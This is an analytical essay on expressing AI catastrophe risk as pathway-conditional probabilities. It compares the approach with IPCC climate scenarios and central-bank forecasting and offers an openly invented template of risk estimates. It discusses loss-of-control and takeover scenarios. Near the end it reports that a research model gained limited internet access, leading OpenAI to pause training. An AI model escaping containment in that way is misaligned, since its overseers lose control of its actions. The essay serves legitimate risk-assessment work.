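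In the Delphi study, each expert had to decide what counted as "pragmatic and cost-effective". Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction might consider a ten-year delay cost-effective, while a company might object to a delay of three months. So the condition includes a judgment about how much expense or delay is acceptable to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues mention a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI as a possible response to risks that ordinary measures can't reduce. If an assessment named the measure and estimated the expense and delay it would cause, readers could decide for themselves whether it is pragmatic.

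### Which costs count, and whose

Scenarios also contain assumptions about who gets what. *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) examined 556 of the IPCC's scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C. In all of them, today's inequalities between regions in income, energy use and emissions continue to 2050. Developed countries also burn more fossil fuel per person in 2050 than developing countries, and remove less carbon dioxide.

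One reply is that the scenarios show where emissions can be cut most cheaply, not who should pay. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* describes the IPCC's investment pathways as "agnostic" about who pays. Rich countries could, for example, pay for solar farms in poor ones. This answers an objection about the cost of cutting emissions, but it doesn't address the finding that people in poor regions still use much less energy in the scenarios.

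Scheifinger and colleagues reached a more favourable result when they checked 574 scenarios against five principles of justice, looking at energy for housing and transport as well as meat. The most common pattern favours regions that are currently worse off. This is compatible with Kanitkar and colleagues' finding because a gap can narrow without closing. If energy use per person falls from 100 to 90 units in a rich region and rises from 20 to 35 in a poor one, the change favours the poor region, but the rich one still uses over twice as much. Scheifinger and colleagues also found that most of the scenarios that fit a principle of justice did not explicitly aim to model a fairer future.

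Van Vuuren and colleagues state that their scenarios "do not explicitly address a range of justice assumptions", explaining that climate models respond to total emissions and hardly at all to which country emits the carbon dioxide. That is a good reason when the scenarios are used to estimate how likely the world is to pass 2°C. But every scenario must still divide effort between countries, and for the first few decades the team based this division on each country's current role because it considered that plausible. Governments that use the scenarios to judge whether their own cuts are adequate could mistake a projection of present behaviour for a fair share.

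With AI, the main question about losses is whether to count the benefits people miss if development slows down. Better medicines might arrive later, for example, and some patients would die waiting. Suppose stricter testing delays benefits worth 1 unit and a halt delays benefits worth 12. The table adds the loss from delay to the expected loss from catastrophe (its probability times its harm).

| Pathway | Risk of catastrophe | Cost of delay | Total if a catastrophe costs 100 | Total if a catastrophe costs 1,000 |
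|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rules | 20% | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Stricter testing | 12% | 1 | 13 | 121 |
| A halt that holds | 3% | 12 | 15 | 42 |

People who agree on every probability could still choose different options. Someone who looks only at the risk would choose the halt, while someone who also counts the delay and puts the harm of a catastrophe at 100 would choose stricter testing. If the catastrophe is extinction and the second person also counts the loss of all future generations, they might put the harm at 1,000 and choose the halt.

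Defining a catastrophe also involves value judgments, and these do affect the probabilities. The Delphi study's top level of harm put political harms alongside a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in seriousness to 100 million deaths. After a pilot, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. The scale left out harm to animals and AI systems, so they warn readers not to take the low ratings for risks to AI welfare as a judgment that these risks are unimportant.

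### Remedies

Using several baselines is the easiest remedy, because a panel that has already estimated the risk for each pathway can compare any two without asking its experts anything more. But publishing several baselines doesn't stop people from picking one, as the reaction to the IEA's outlook showed. Putting two comparisons in the same sentence would help, because that is harder to misquote than two separate scenarios. For example, a panel could write, "Stricter testing would lower the risk by 8 points compared with today's rules and by 18 compared with a race."

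Wider participation can bring in options and concerns that modellers overlook. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026) note in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* that most groups that build these models are in Europe, North America and Japan. The 2026 scenario team set up an advisory group of more than 80 people from around the world and held several rounds of review, but its scenarios left out explicit assumptions about justice. Pachauri and colleagues want underrepresented communities to help design scenarios instead of only commenting on them.

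Participants also need a say in which scenarios an assessment uses. In *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (2023), the advocacy group Third World Network objects that the IPCC's authors set the criteria that reduced 2,425 submitted scenarios to 1,202. Some selection is necessary because submitted scenarios may contain errors, but the criteria can also exclude unusual futures.

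In the Delphi study, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. The panel considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. Members of the public don't need to estimate probabilities to help decide which policies and costs the experts should assess. However, participation also lets powerful interests influence the scenarios. For example, a government can press for the baseline it prefers, and outsiders may find it hard to distinguish consultation from political pressure.

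Designers can also state their value assumptions. The IPCC workshop's group on justice wanted assessments to disclose the assumptions about distribution in scenarios, show how the outcomes are distributed, and draw on a broad range of views about fairness. This is worth doing, but designers can only disclose the assumptions they notice. Pachauri and colleagues, many of whom work with these models, admit that modellers may treat conventions as technical necessities. For example, modellers often don't question the assumption of continuous economic growth. *Scenarios* adds that even assumptions stated in the original publication often get lost when other people use the scenario.

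Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch made a more ambitious proposal in 2015, in which experts act as mapmakers. They think facts and values are too closely connected for experts to supply the facts while politicians separately choose the goals. They propose that experts and the people affected explore several policy routes that reflect different values, and describe the consequences of each, including side effects. Policymakers can then revise their goals as well as their methods, because a goal may look less attractive once they see what reaching it would involve.

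For AI, such a map could show each route's risk of catastrophe, the benefits gained or lost, who would bear the burdens, and which untested technologies the route relies on. A reader who cares mainly about people alive today and one who gives equal weight to future generations could then choose different routes from the same map. Making the map would take much more work than listing risks, and experts may know even less about the benefits of AI in 2050 than about its dangers.

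Somebody still has to decide which options the scenarios include. Edenhofer co-chaired the part of the IPCC's 2014 assessment on cutting emissions and set out to explore the "solution space". Carbon removal was central to the 76 scenarios that Anderson and Peters took from that assessment. Experts can only include options that researchers have studied, so funders would have to support work on neglected ones, such as methods for verifying an AI halt, before a panel could say much about them.

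## Who still needs a single overall probability?

People who can choose between pathways only need to compare them, but everyone else also has to weigh how likely each pathway is. Insurers, investors, most countries and cities planning sea walls have to act while several pathways are still possible, even if climate researchers never agree on whether official scenarios should include probabilities.

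In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004), Dessai and Hulme reviewed the question for people who have to adapt to climate change, and concluded that it was still unsettled. They thought one obstacle to prediction was "largely intractable": reflexivity, meaning that people may respond to a prediction in ways that change the outcome. But this is a bigger obstacle for the IPCC, whose readers include governments, than for a city, whose private guess about emissions affects little beyond its own plans, such as how high to build a sea wall. Dessai and Hulme also saw promise in methods that combine conditional probabilities with scenarios, which is roughly what a city has to do.

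### When a rough weight is enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small country accepts that a serious AI disaster is 25% likely under weak international governance and 5% likely under strong governance. For $1 billion it can build backup systems for power and payments, which would save it $10 billion if the disaster happened. The backups therefore pay off, on average, if the overall risk is above 10%. If *p* is the probability of weak governance, the country should build them if

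$$25\% \times p + 5\% \times (1-p) > 10\%, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

As with the port's sea wall, ministers who disagree about *p* need a better estimate only if some put it above one quarter and others below. The country could ignore the weights if the backups cost $300 million, because they would pay off even under strong governance, or if they cost $3 billion, because they wouldn't pay off under either scenario.

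An insurer has a harder problem because it must set a price instead of answering yes or no. If a policy pays $1 million when the disaster happens, the expected payout is $50,000 under strong governance and $250,000 under weak governance. Each 10-point increase in the probability of weak governance adds $20,000 to the overall expected payout. Unlike a city that has built a sea wall, the insurer can revise its decision every year by selling one-year policies and changing the price as the politics becomes clearer.

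The need for weights also depends on how far ahead a decision reaches. For *Climatic implications of revised IPCC emissions scenarios* (2001), Dessai and Hulme ran a simple climate model 25,000 times on 24 scenarios, which combined four storylines with six levels of climate policy. The storylines gave almost the same warming until about 2050. By 2100, the chance of more than 2.75°C of warming was about 9% in B1, the clean and globalised world, and 49% in A2, a divided world with fast population growth. (The paper gives 91% and 51% as the chances of "at least" 2.75°C, but this must mean "at most", or the cleaner world would be the hotter one.) Weights therefore matter for planning a barrier meant to last until 2100, but hardly for a road that will last 20 years. The 9% and 49% also depend on some weights, since Dessai and Hulme treated all six levels of climate policy as equally likely.

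Planners can't easily wait for better science. In *Probabilities aren't so scary* (2008), Murphy warned them that a decade of hard work on climate models had barely changed the range of projections. The IPCC did narrow its range for climate sensitivity in 2021, but 13 years is a long delay for a planner who has to build a wall. Better physics also wouldn't show which emissions path the world will take.

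### Weights for investors

An asset's value depends on the income people expect from it, and calculating that expected income requires probabilities. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) make this argument in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, a paper for the EDHEC Climate Institute. They note that investors can judge an ordinary financial scenario against decades of market history, but have no such history for the warming ahead. They therefore use two methods to estimate how strongly governments will cut emissions.

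The elicitation method starts from the range of climate policies that economists recommend. It then corrects for the gap between that advice and what governments do, since governments have largely ignored such advice for about half a century. The maximum-entropy method instead uses a few known facts and picks the most spread-out distribution that fits them, which adds as few assumptions as possible. The main facts are that the world is very unlikely to spend a larger share of its income on cutting emissions than on health care (8–10%), and that today's price for emission permits is a rough measure of how strict policy is now.

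Both methods put the chance that warming in 2100 will be within 1.5°C at a few percent at most. Median warming is around 2.75°C, and the chance of exceeding 3°C is about 35–40%. Halving or nearly doubling the permit price changes these results relatively little. Rebonato and colleagues conclude that damage from warming will probably cost more than the shift away from fossil fuels, which is useful for an investor to know even if the exact percentages are wrong.

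They find it reassuring that the two methods agree. But both methods use the same limits on spending, today's carbon price and the same climate-economy model, so they could easily share an error. The median is almost the same as the 2.7°C that Hausfather's review found for a world that keeps its current policies, although Hausfather expects policy to strengthen. This disagreement is mostly about politics, and an investor who thinks governments will start to follow economists' advice should use lower figures.

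### Choosing without agreed weights

Robust decision making follows the "assess-risk-of-policy" order that Lempert and colleagues recommend, testing options in many possible futures before considering probabilities. Analysts and decision-makers begin by agreeing on the options, the uncertainties and what counts as success. They then run simulations to find the conditions that make an option fail, change the option to cope with those conditions, and test it again. Finally, they compare the remaining options and ask whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to matter.

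In 2012, Lempert, Ryan Sriver and Klaus Keller used the method to study whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen four facilities against extreme sea-level rise at their next upgrade. They looked for the conditions under which strengthening would pay for itself, then compared these with evidence on how fast the sea might rise. Strengthening deserved serious consideration at only one facility. At the other three, it would have had to cost 5 to 250 times less to merit the same. The port could therefore rule out most of the work without an agreed probability of extreme sea-level rise. The team later compared the method with a full probabilistic analysis of the port, and the two led to similar recommendations.

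One objection is that choosing the scenarios reintroduces the weights. Suppose a country compares three levels of preparation for AI by their regret, which is how much worse each level turns out than the best level for the same pathway. The costs below are invented and in billions of dollars.

| Preparation | Cost if development is guarded | Cost if it is fast | Cost if there is an all-out race | Largest regret without the race | Largest regret with the race |
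|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 300 | 65 | 240 |
| Moderate | 18 | 45 | 150 | 10 | 90 |
| Full | 40 | 35 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

If the country considers only guarded and fast development, moderate preparation has the smallest worst-case regret. Adding an all-out race shifts that result to full preparation, even though nobody has said whether the chance of a race is one in five or one in a million. Counting the futures in which an option succeeds doesn't solve this problem, because a simple count gives every simulated future the same weight.

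The last step of the method is a partial answer, since decision-makers can judge whether the race is likely enough to worry about. They can't do that for a scenario the analysts left out.

### Forecasts of one's own decisions

Budget offices and central banks have some readers who can change the outcome and others who can't. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) works for Congress, and its baseline projections assume that current law generally stays the same. If a tax cut is due to expire, the CBO normally assumes it will, even when nearly everyone expects Congress to extend it.

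In August 2012, with large tax cuts due to expire within months, the CBO's baseline projected that federal debt would fall to about 58% of GDP by 2022. The CBO also published an alternative projection in which Congress extended the tax cuts and cancelled planned spending cuts, and debt rose to about 90%. The following January, Congress made most of the tax cuts permanent. The baseline was still useful to members of Congress, who needed to know what an extension would cost and didn't need a forecast of their own vote. But the 58% figure would have badly misled an investor in government bonds, who needed to know how Congress was likely to vote.

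The assumption can also become a political issue. In 2025 the CBO estimated that the Senate's tax bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years, compared with current law. Senate Republicans preferred a baseline in which expiring tax cuts continued, and against that baseline the bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee bases its central forecast on the future interest rates implied by financial markets, even though it sets the rate itself. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting at its request. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he explains that using market rates lets the Committee avoid taking a public position on future rates. For taxes and spending, the Committee generally counts only what the government has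 announced.

These assumptions have sometimes produced forecasts that the Committee almost certainly didn't believe:

- In February 2021 it projected high unemployment because it had to assume that the government's pandemic support for wages would end, although people widely expected an extension.
- In August 2022 it projected high inflation and a long recession, on the assumption that the government would do nothing about households' energy bills.
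- In November 2022 it projected another long recession, largely because markets implied higher interest rates than the Committee probably expected to set.

The practice is also circular. Traders try to predict what the Committee will do, the Committee bases its forecast on their prediction, and its decision then changes what they predict. At times the Committee used this to send a signal. If it forecast inflation above the 2% target in two or three years, traders could infer that rates would need to be higher than they had assumed. Taylor (2026), a Committee member, calls this circularity "a convoluted fixed-point problem" in *Central reservations*, and adds that market rates have been a very poor guide to actual rates for at least 20 years. Even so, Coroneo (2026), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate by common benchmarks, despite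 large recent errors.

The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand publish forecasts of their own interest rates instead. Their staff told Bernanke that markets treat these as forecasts, not promises, and sometimes disagree with them. This is some evidence that a decision-maker can publish forecasts of its own choices without committing itself to them. Bernanke left the Bank to consider later whether to publish such forecasts. He recommended that it publish alternative scenarios, give the central forecast less prominence, and warn readers clearly when it doubts the assumptions. He also wanted it to drop its fan charts, which show the range of uncertainty around a forecast.

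The Bank has adopted some of this. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes a new report that includes scenarios where appropriate, and minutes in which each member explains their own view. The Bank kept a central projection that most of the Committee considers a reasonable baseline, and kept the fan charts for the time being. After conflict in the Middle East raised energy prices, the Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central projection. In July the Bank brought back the central projection alongside two scenarios, but all three still used market interest rates. The Bank has therefore changed how it presents uncertainty more than it has changed the assumption that Bernanke criticised.

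The April scenarios show what readers lose without weights. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% in two of them and at over 6% in the third. According to Taylor, Bank of England staff had set energy prices in the third at about the 95th percentile of what options markets implied. By November the Bank expected inflation to reach around 5% in the middle of 2027, roughly halfway between those peaks. A household choosing a mortgage in April would have wanted to know how seriously to take the 6%. The Committee needed to know too. It didn't need a probability for the interest rate, which it set itself, but it did need one for energy prices. The Bank acknowledged that its simple rules for setting rates assumed everyone knew which scenario would happen, and that the Committee had to use its judgment because nobody did.

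### The case for an overall AI figure

Taylor argues that scenarios can't replace a central forecast, because households, companies and investors need to know what is most likely. If the Bank doesn't tell them, markets and commentators will. Schneider made a similar argument about emissions scenarios. It also applies to AI risk, because people who get only conditional figures may adopt the scenario probabilities of whoever is most confident.

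An overall figure is particularly useful for comparing AI with other dangers. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. All three estimates allow for how people will probably respond, so a foundation can compare them. If it compared the risk from AI under a reckless race with the risk from pandemics under sensible precautions, it would exaggerate the difference. The foundation would still need to find out how much its money could reduce each risk, but it can use the overall figures to decide which dangers are worth investigating.

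People also need an overall probability to plan their own lives. Suppose someone is saving for retirement in 30 years and thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe will make the savings worthless. That risk lowers the expected value of the savings about as much as earning 0.35 percentage points less interest a year, which is little reason to stop saving. If the chance is 60%, the effect is about 3 points a year, and spending more now starts to make sense. The saver therefore needs an estimate good enough to distinguish 10% from 60%, but not 5% from 15%.

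Speakers also need an overall probability to be honest about what they expect. The head of an AI company could truthfully say that the risk is only 3% if a halt holds for 50 years, while expecting no halt and planning to race. A campaigner could quote the risk assuming no safety effort, while expecting a good deal of it. Both statements could be correct and still mislead, much as the Bank's recession forecasts did. Bernanke advised adding explanations to such forecasts "sufficient to penetrate media coverage", which is difficult when the number is more memorable than the explanation. Asking "And what do you think will happen?" is simpler, though listeners should also ask the head of an AI company what the company plans to do.

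## What would pathway-based likelihood statements for AI contain?

A claim such as "the risk is 3% if a halt holds for 50 years" means little until people agree on what counts as a halt and which outcome the 3% refers to. Climate researchers get such definitions from a shared set of scenarios. Several groups have published sets of scenarios for AI, but none of these sets gives a numerical likelihood of catastrophe for each scenario.

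### The sets that exist

The four futures that Barnett and Scher describe come closest to policy pathways, because they differ in who controls AI development and how. Barnett and Scher rate each future on four dangers. One is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a global authoritarian regime.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
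| Off Switch and Halt | low | low | low | mid |
| US National Project | high | low | high | high |
| Light-Touch | high | high | mid | mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | mid | low | high | mid |

They consider a halt the most credible way to avoid extinction, though "not a complete strategy", since the world would still have to decide how to resume. They call the other three "reckless and dangerous".

The ratings rank the scenarios but don't show how far apart they are. "High" could mean 20% or 90%, and a policy that halved the risk might leave the rating unchanged. Barnett and Scher say that the ratings follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios, so the ratings partly reflect how the scenarios are defined. They list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a drawback, and the three "low" ratings seem to be conditional on the halt succeeding.

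Other sets vary the technology instead of the policy. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, without assigning them probabilities. The experts consulted for the paper mostly expected something like "slows" or "continues", but thought a much wider range plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of researchers, uses the same four trajectories and finds little agreement on which is most likely. Neither publication estimates the risk of catastrophe in each trajectory.

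The newest scenarios are the five that the British Government Office for Science published in June 2026. They combine six uncertainties, including AI's capability, its security, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. The method dates from 2023, when the office used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, and experts then chose five of the remaining 13 because they were diverse and informative, not because they were likely.

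The office left out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario. This fits Savage's division between acts and states, with Britain's choices as the acts and everybody else's as part of the state. Another government would therefore have to rebuild the scenarios before using them in the same way. The office warns that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention", but leaves likelihoods out of scope.

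The studies that do give likelihoods use much less detailed scenarios. The Delphi panel's experts worked from about a sentence on each policy, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel worked from a level of AI capability. So detailed pathways and numerical risk estimates both exist, but in different publications.

### Nothing yet plays the part of emissions

Linking policy to risk is harder for AI than for climate, because climate researchers can use emissions to connect policy with warming. Governments can influence emissions, statisticians can measure them in tonnes, and tested physics links them to temperature. In the IPCC's 2021 assessment, Allan and colleagues estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C. To estimate warming from known emissions, researchers can largely ignore whether a rich or poor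 society produced them.

The computing used to train a model is the most obvious candidate for defining AI pathways. It is a physical quantity that developers pay for, so governments could limit it. It also has a fairly regular relationship with performance, described by "scaling laws". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these laws have held as models grew a million times larger. But they are patterns in past data that could break down, and they predict technical scores, which are only distantly related to outcomes such as deaths or loss of control.

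A unit of computing also buys more capability each year, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2030 will do much the same as a tonne today. Studies suggest that better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year, though the true rate could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. At threefold, a limit that stayed fixed for four years would end up allowing what takes

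$$3^4 = 81$$

times as much computing today. Differences between models can be just as misleading. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on many tests. Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by giving it more computing while it works, which a figure for training leaves out.

We could instead measure capability directly. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. METR measures some models late and skips others.

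The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Hobbs and colleagues report that GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success but only 26 minutes at 80%. Horizons had also been growing at different rates across fields, doubling about every seven months for software tasks but only every 20 months for self-driving cars. Hobbs and colleagues don't use the measure for tasks longer than one month, where they assume it is no longer a useful indicator.

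METR has already had to expand its tests to keep up with improving models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that take humans at least eight hours. The researchers had timed humans on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was still 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old tests.

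Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't be enough to define a pathway, because capability is only weakly linked to harm. AI passed a virology test years ahead of forecasts, but a later panel's estimate of the risk of an epidemic was no higher than the earlier baseline. A pathway defined by capability would also mix people's choices with the results of those choices.

The strength of safeguards is closest to what a safety policy changes, but it has no common unit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but nobody knows how much more dangerous a delay of 350 seconds would be. A safeguard that works on today's models may also fail on stronger ones, and the Government Office for Science expects safety to become harder to evaluate as systems improve.

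Risk may depend on how far capability exceeds safeguards. If so, the right measure would be some combination of these measures, but nobody has a tested formula for combining them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tries to fill in the steps between an AI system and a disaster. In one example, the hazard is a model able to help with weapons, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass death. Chin thinks these steps need to be spelled out because people usually describe extinction from AI in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms". Chin's diagrams of the steps help show where a policy might intervene, but they contain no probabilities.

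An AI pathway therefore has to be a list of conditions, and experts have to judge what those conditions imply for the risk. The amount of computing used could be one of the conditions, but it can't stand in for the rest the way emissions do in climate pathways.

### The reference-class objection

Some critics think experts have no basis for such judgments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for human extinction from AI.

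One way to support a probability estimate is to point to similar past cases, known as a reference class. Car insurers can use the records of millions of drivers, but human extinction from AI has no comparable record. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes, but neither shows how likely we are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

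Another way to estimate likelihood is to use a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from the size and frequency of the thousands of small impacts they have seen. They can also use physics and nuclear test data to work out how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

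That leaves the forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting AI extinction, and that ordinary scoring barely detects people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the score is based on squared errors, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

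The trillion figure comes from a set-up in which only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. People can test forecasts of rare events much sooner if they score many such forecasts, as in the earlier example of 100 incidents. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there are no such events to score for human extinction.

Making an estimate conditional on policy does not answer their objection. The forecaster no longer has to guess what governments will do, but must still judge how dangerous AI would be on that pathway, with the same lack of past cases and theory. Disagreement about politics is probably a minor part of the problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more, which is 48 times as high. Two experts who accepted the earlier invented figures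 of 23% for fast development and 8.6% for guarded development could differ by a factor of at most 2.7, whatever policies they expected. For politics alone to explain the gap in the tournament, some pathway would have to be at least 48 times as dangerous as another.

Adding conditions could even make the problem worse by making a guess look like a climate assessment. A table of risks for five pathways looks more scientific than a single P(doom), even if both are guesses by the same people.

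A reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgment about an unprecedented event. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. I find no good answer to this in the evidence about probabilities. Their answer is that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. This is a respectable principle of legitimacy, but it does not make a low estimate of the risk better supported than a high one.

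Another reply is that parts of the chain do have reference classes. People have stolen software, evaded audits and broken treaties many times, so forecasters can estimate the chance that somebody steals a model's weights or that a company skips a required test. This limits the guesswork mostly to the last steps, from a dangerous system to a worldwide catastrophe, which have no precedent.

A second reader raised the same problem that Christiano had with "no effort" as a baseline. Safety work is partly ordinary product development, so AI, unlike climate, has no clean "no mitigation" case to measure from. The reader concluded that this makes probabilities of AI extinction useless. It rules out some baselines, but a legislature can still compare two specified laws without knowing what would happen if nobody made any effort.

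The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's likelihood, which helps it report findings based on weak evidence. For example, Allan and colleagues write that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions. They have low confidence in that figure because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough, and they don't give it a probability. An AI panel could do the same, or give a wide range and state that the range rests on judgment.

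Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts can be useful outside public policy, and want any that reach policymakers to come with a clear account of the method and evidence. Their objection is strong against quoting 5% as if it had been measured, but weaker against giving a range of 0.5–10% with a warning. However, a range that wide can settle a decision only if the best choice is the same at 0.5% and 10%.

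### A template, with two invented examples

A usable statement would name the people who make the choice, what they choose and by when. It would also give the period, the threshold for a catastrophe, the likelihood, the strength of the evidence and a date after which nobody should rely on it. The table fills this in for two pathways, as a panel might have done in January 2027. **Everything in it is invented, including the numbers.**

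| | Voluntary audits | Licensed training |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | the American and Chinese governments | the same |
| Choice by 1 July 2027 | neither country requires a licence to train AI | both have laws in force that require a licence for training above a stated amount of computing |
| Safety checks | companies hire outside auditors and decide what to do about the findings | a company must pass an outside audit to get a licence, and regulators can stop training |
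| Model weights | companies decide whether to release them | no release above the licence threshold |
| Assumed in both | no AI accident has killed more than 1,000 people by July 2027 | the same |
| Left uncertain | speed of progress, quality of audits, later laws | speed of progress, compliance, later repeal |
| Period | July 2027 to June 2032 | the same |
| Outcome | over a million deaths within a year that would not have happened without AI | the same |
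| Likelihood | 0.5–10% | 0.2–5% |
| Strength of evidence | low: expert judgment, with some data on smaller incidents | very low: the same, and no country has tried such a system |
| Expires | 31 December 2027, or earlier if a listed event occurs | the same |

The ranges here cover the middle 80% of the panel's individual estimates. Unlike the IPCC's ranges for warming, they measure how much the experts disagree. The experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

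The panel should also report how much each expert expects licensing to change the risk, because a reader who sees that the two ranges overlap might conclude that licensing makes no clear difference. The ranges could overlap even if every expert thought licensing would halve the risk, since one might expect a fall from 10% to 5% and another a fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. In this example, the panel might write that most members think licensing would lower the risk by 20–70%.

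The conditions cover only what governments choose by a certain date, so the 0.2–5% range accounts for the chance of bad enforcement or later repeal. The assumption about accidents is there so that experts don't treat the licensing laws as a sign of disaster. A full version would also explain why the governments acted, name who judges whether each condition was met, and give the experts' reasons.

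### Which pathway was the world on in 2026?

If a panel had published the same template a year earlier, with every date moved back by a year, readers could easily have ruled out the licensing pathway, because the United States and China had no such licensing laws in force by July 2026. But the world didn't fit the other column neatly either, because the leading companies had not yet made a joint commitment to outside audits.

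The year's main events also gave mixed evidence about whether companies will pause. In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited that decision in a November statement, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, Axios, 2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

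A panel that tracked companies' promises would have recorded a move towards less caution in February, while one that tracked their conduct would have recorded a move towards more caution in August and September. Conduct seems better to track, since a promise to pause lowers the risk only if the company keeps it. But a pause can be a sign of greater danger as well as greater caution. OpenAI's second pause followed a failure of containment, so a year with two pauses may have been more dangerous than a year with none.

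In December 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The agreement put into practice voluntary commitments they had signed with the president in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were not due until the end of January 2027. On 5 December, a panel could therefore record that the companies had agreed to audits, but not that the audits had taken place or how strict they would be.

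In Barnett and Scher's terms, the world was mostly in Light-Touch, since companies still made most of the decisions. It had moved a little towards a US National Project, as the White House arranged commitments and the government suspended foreigners' access to two models. It was far from a halt, because one company's pauses of about two weeks did not bind its rivals or create any means of stopping them. Barnett and Scher sensibly expected reality to be a mix of their scenarios, but this meant nobody could say whether a risk estimate for pure Light-Touch applied to 2026.

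The template gives a clearer answer because its conditions are narrower, but they omit a lot. Almost nothing that happened in AI governance in 2026 would change which column applies. A panel could add a column for every combination of audits, pauses and export rules, but it would soon have more pathways than experts could assess.

### How often a set would need revising

Climate researchers took about a decade to replace their last set of scenarios, but AI scenarios go out of date much faster. The British government's first set, described in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, dates from 2023 and was published in 2025. By June 2026 the office had replaced it, merging two scenarios, adding a new one, and changing several scores on its scales of 1 to 5. It cut the safety score for the scenario with the most advanced AI from 4 to 1.

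Technical assumptions can fail even sooner. In their "progress continues" scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the time horizon for software tasks keeps doubling every seven months. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, that gives about four hours by February 2026, when their paper appeared. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of about 12 hours for that month. The gap could be smaller than it looks because measurements of long tasks are uncertain, but other evidence also suggests that growth has been faster than assumed. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with the 3.3-fold that a seven-month doubling implies, and expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

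Faster progress like this would change the likelihoods, because the experts assumed some range of progress when they gave them. It wouldn't move the world to a different column of the template, since the columns describe laws and audits. A panel could therefore keep its pathways for a year or two and update the likelihoods more often.

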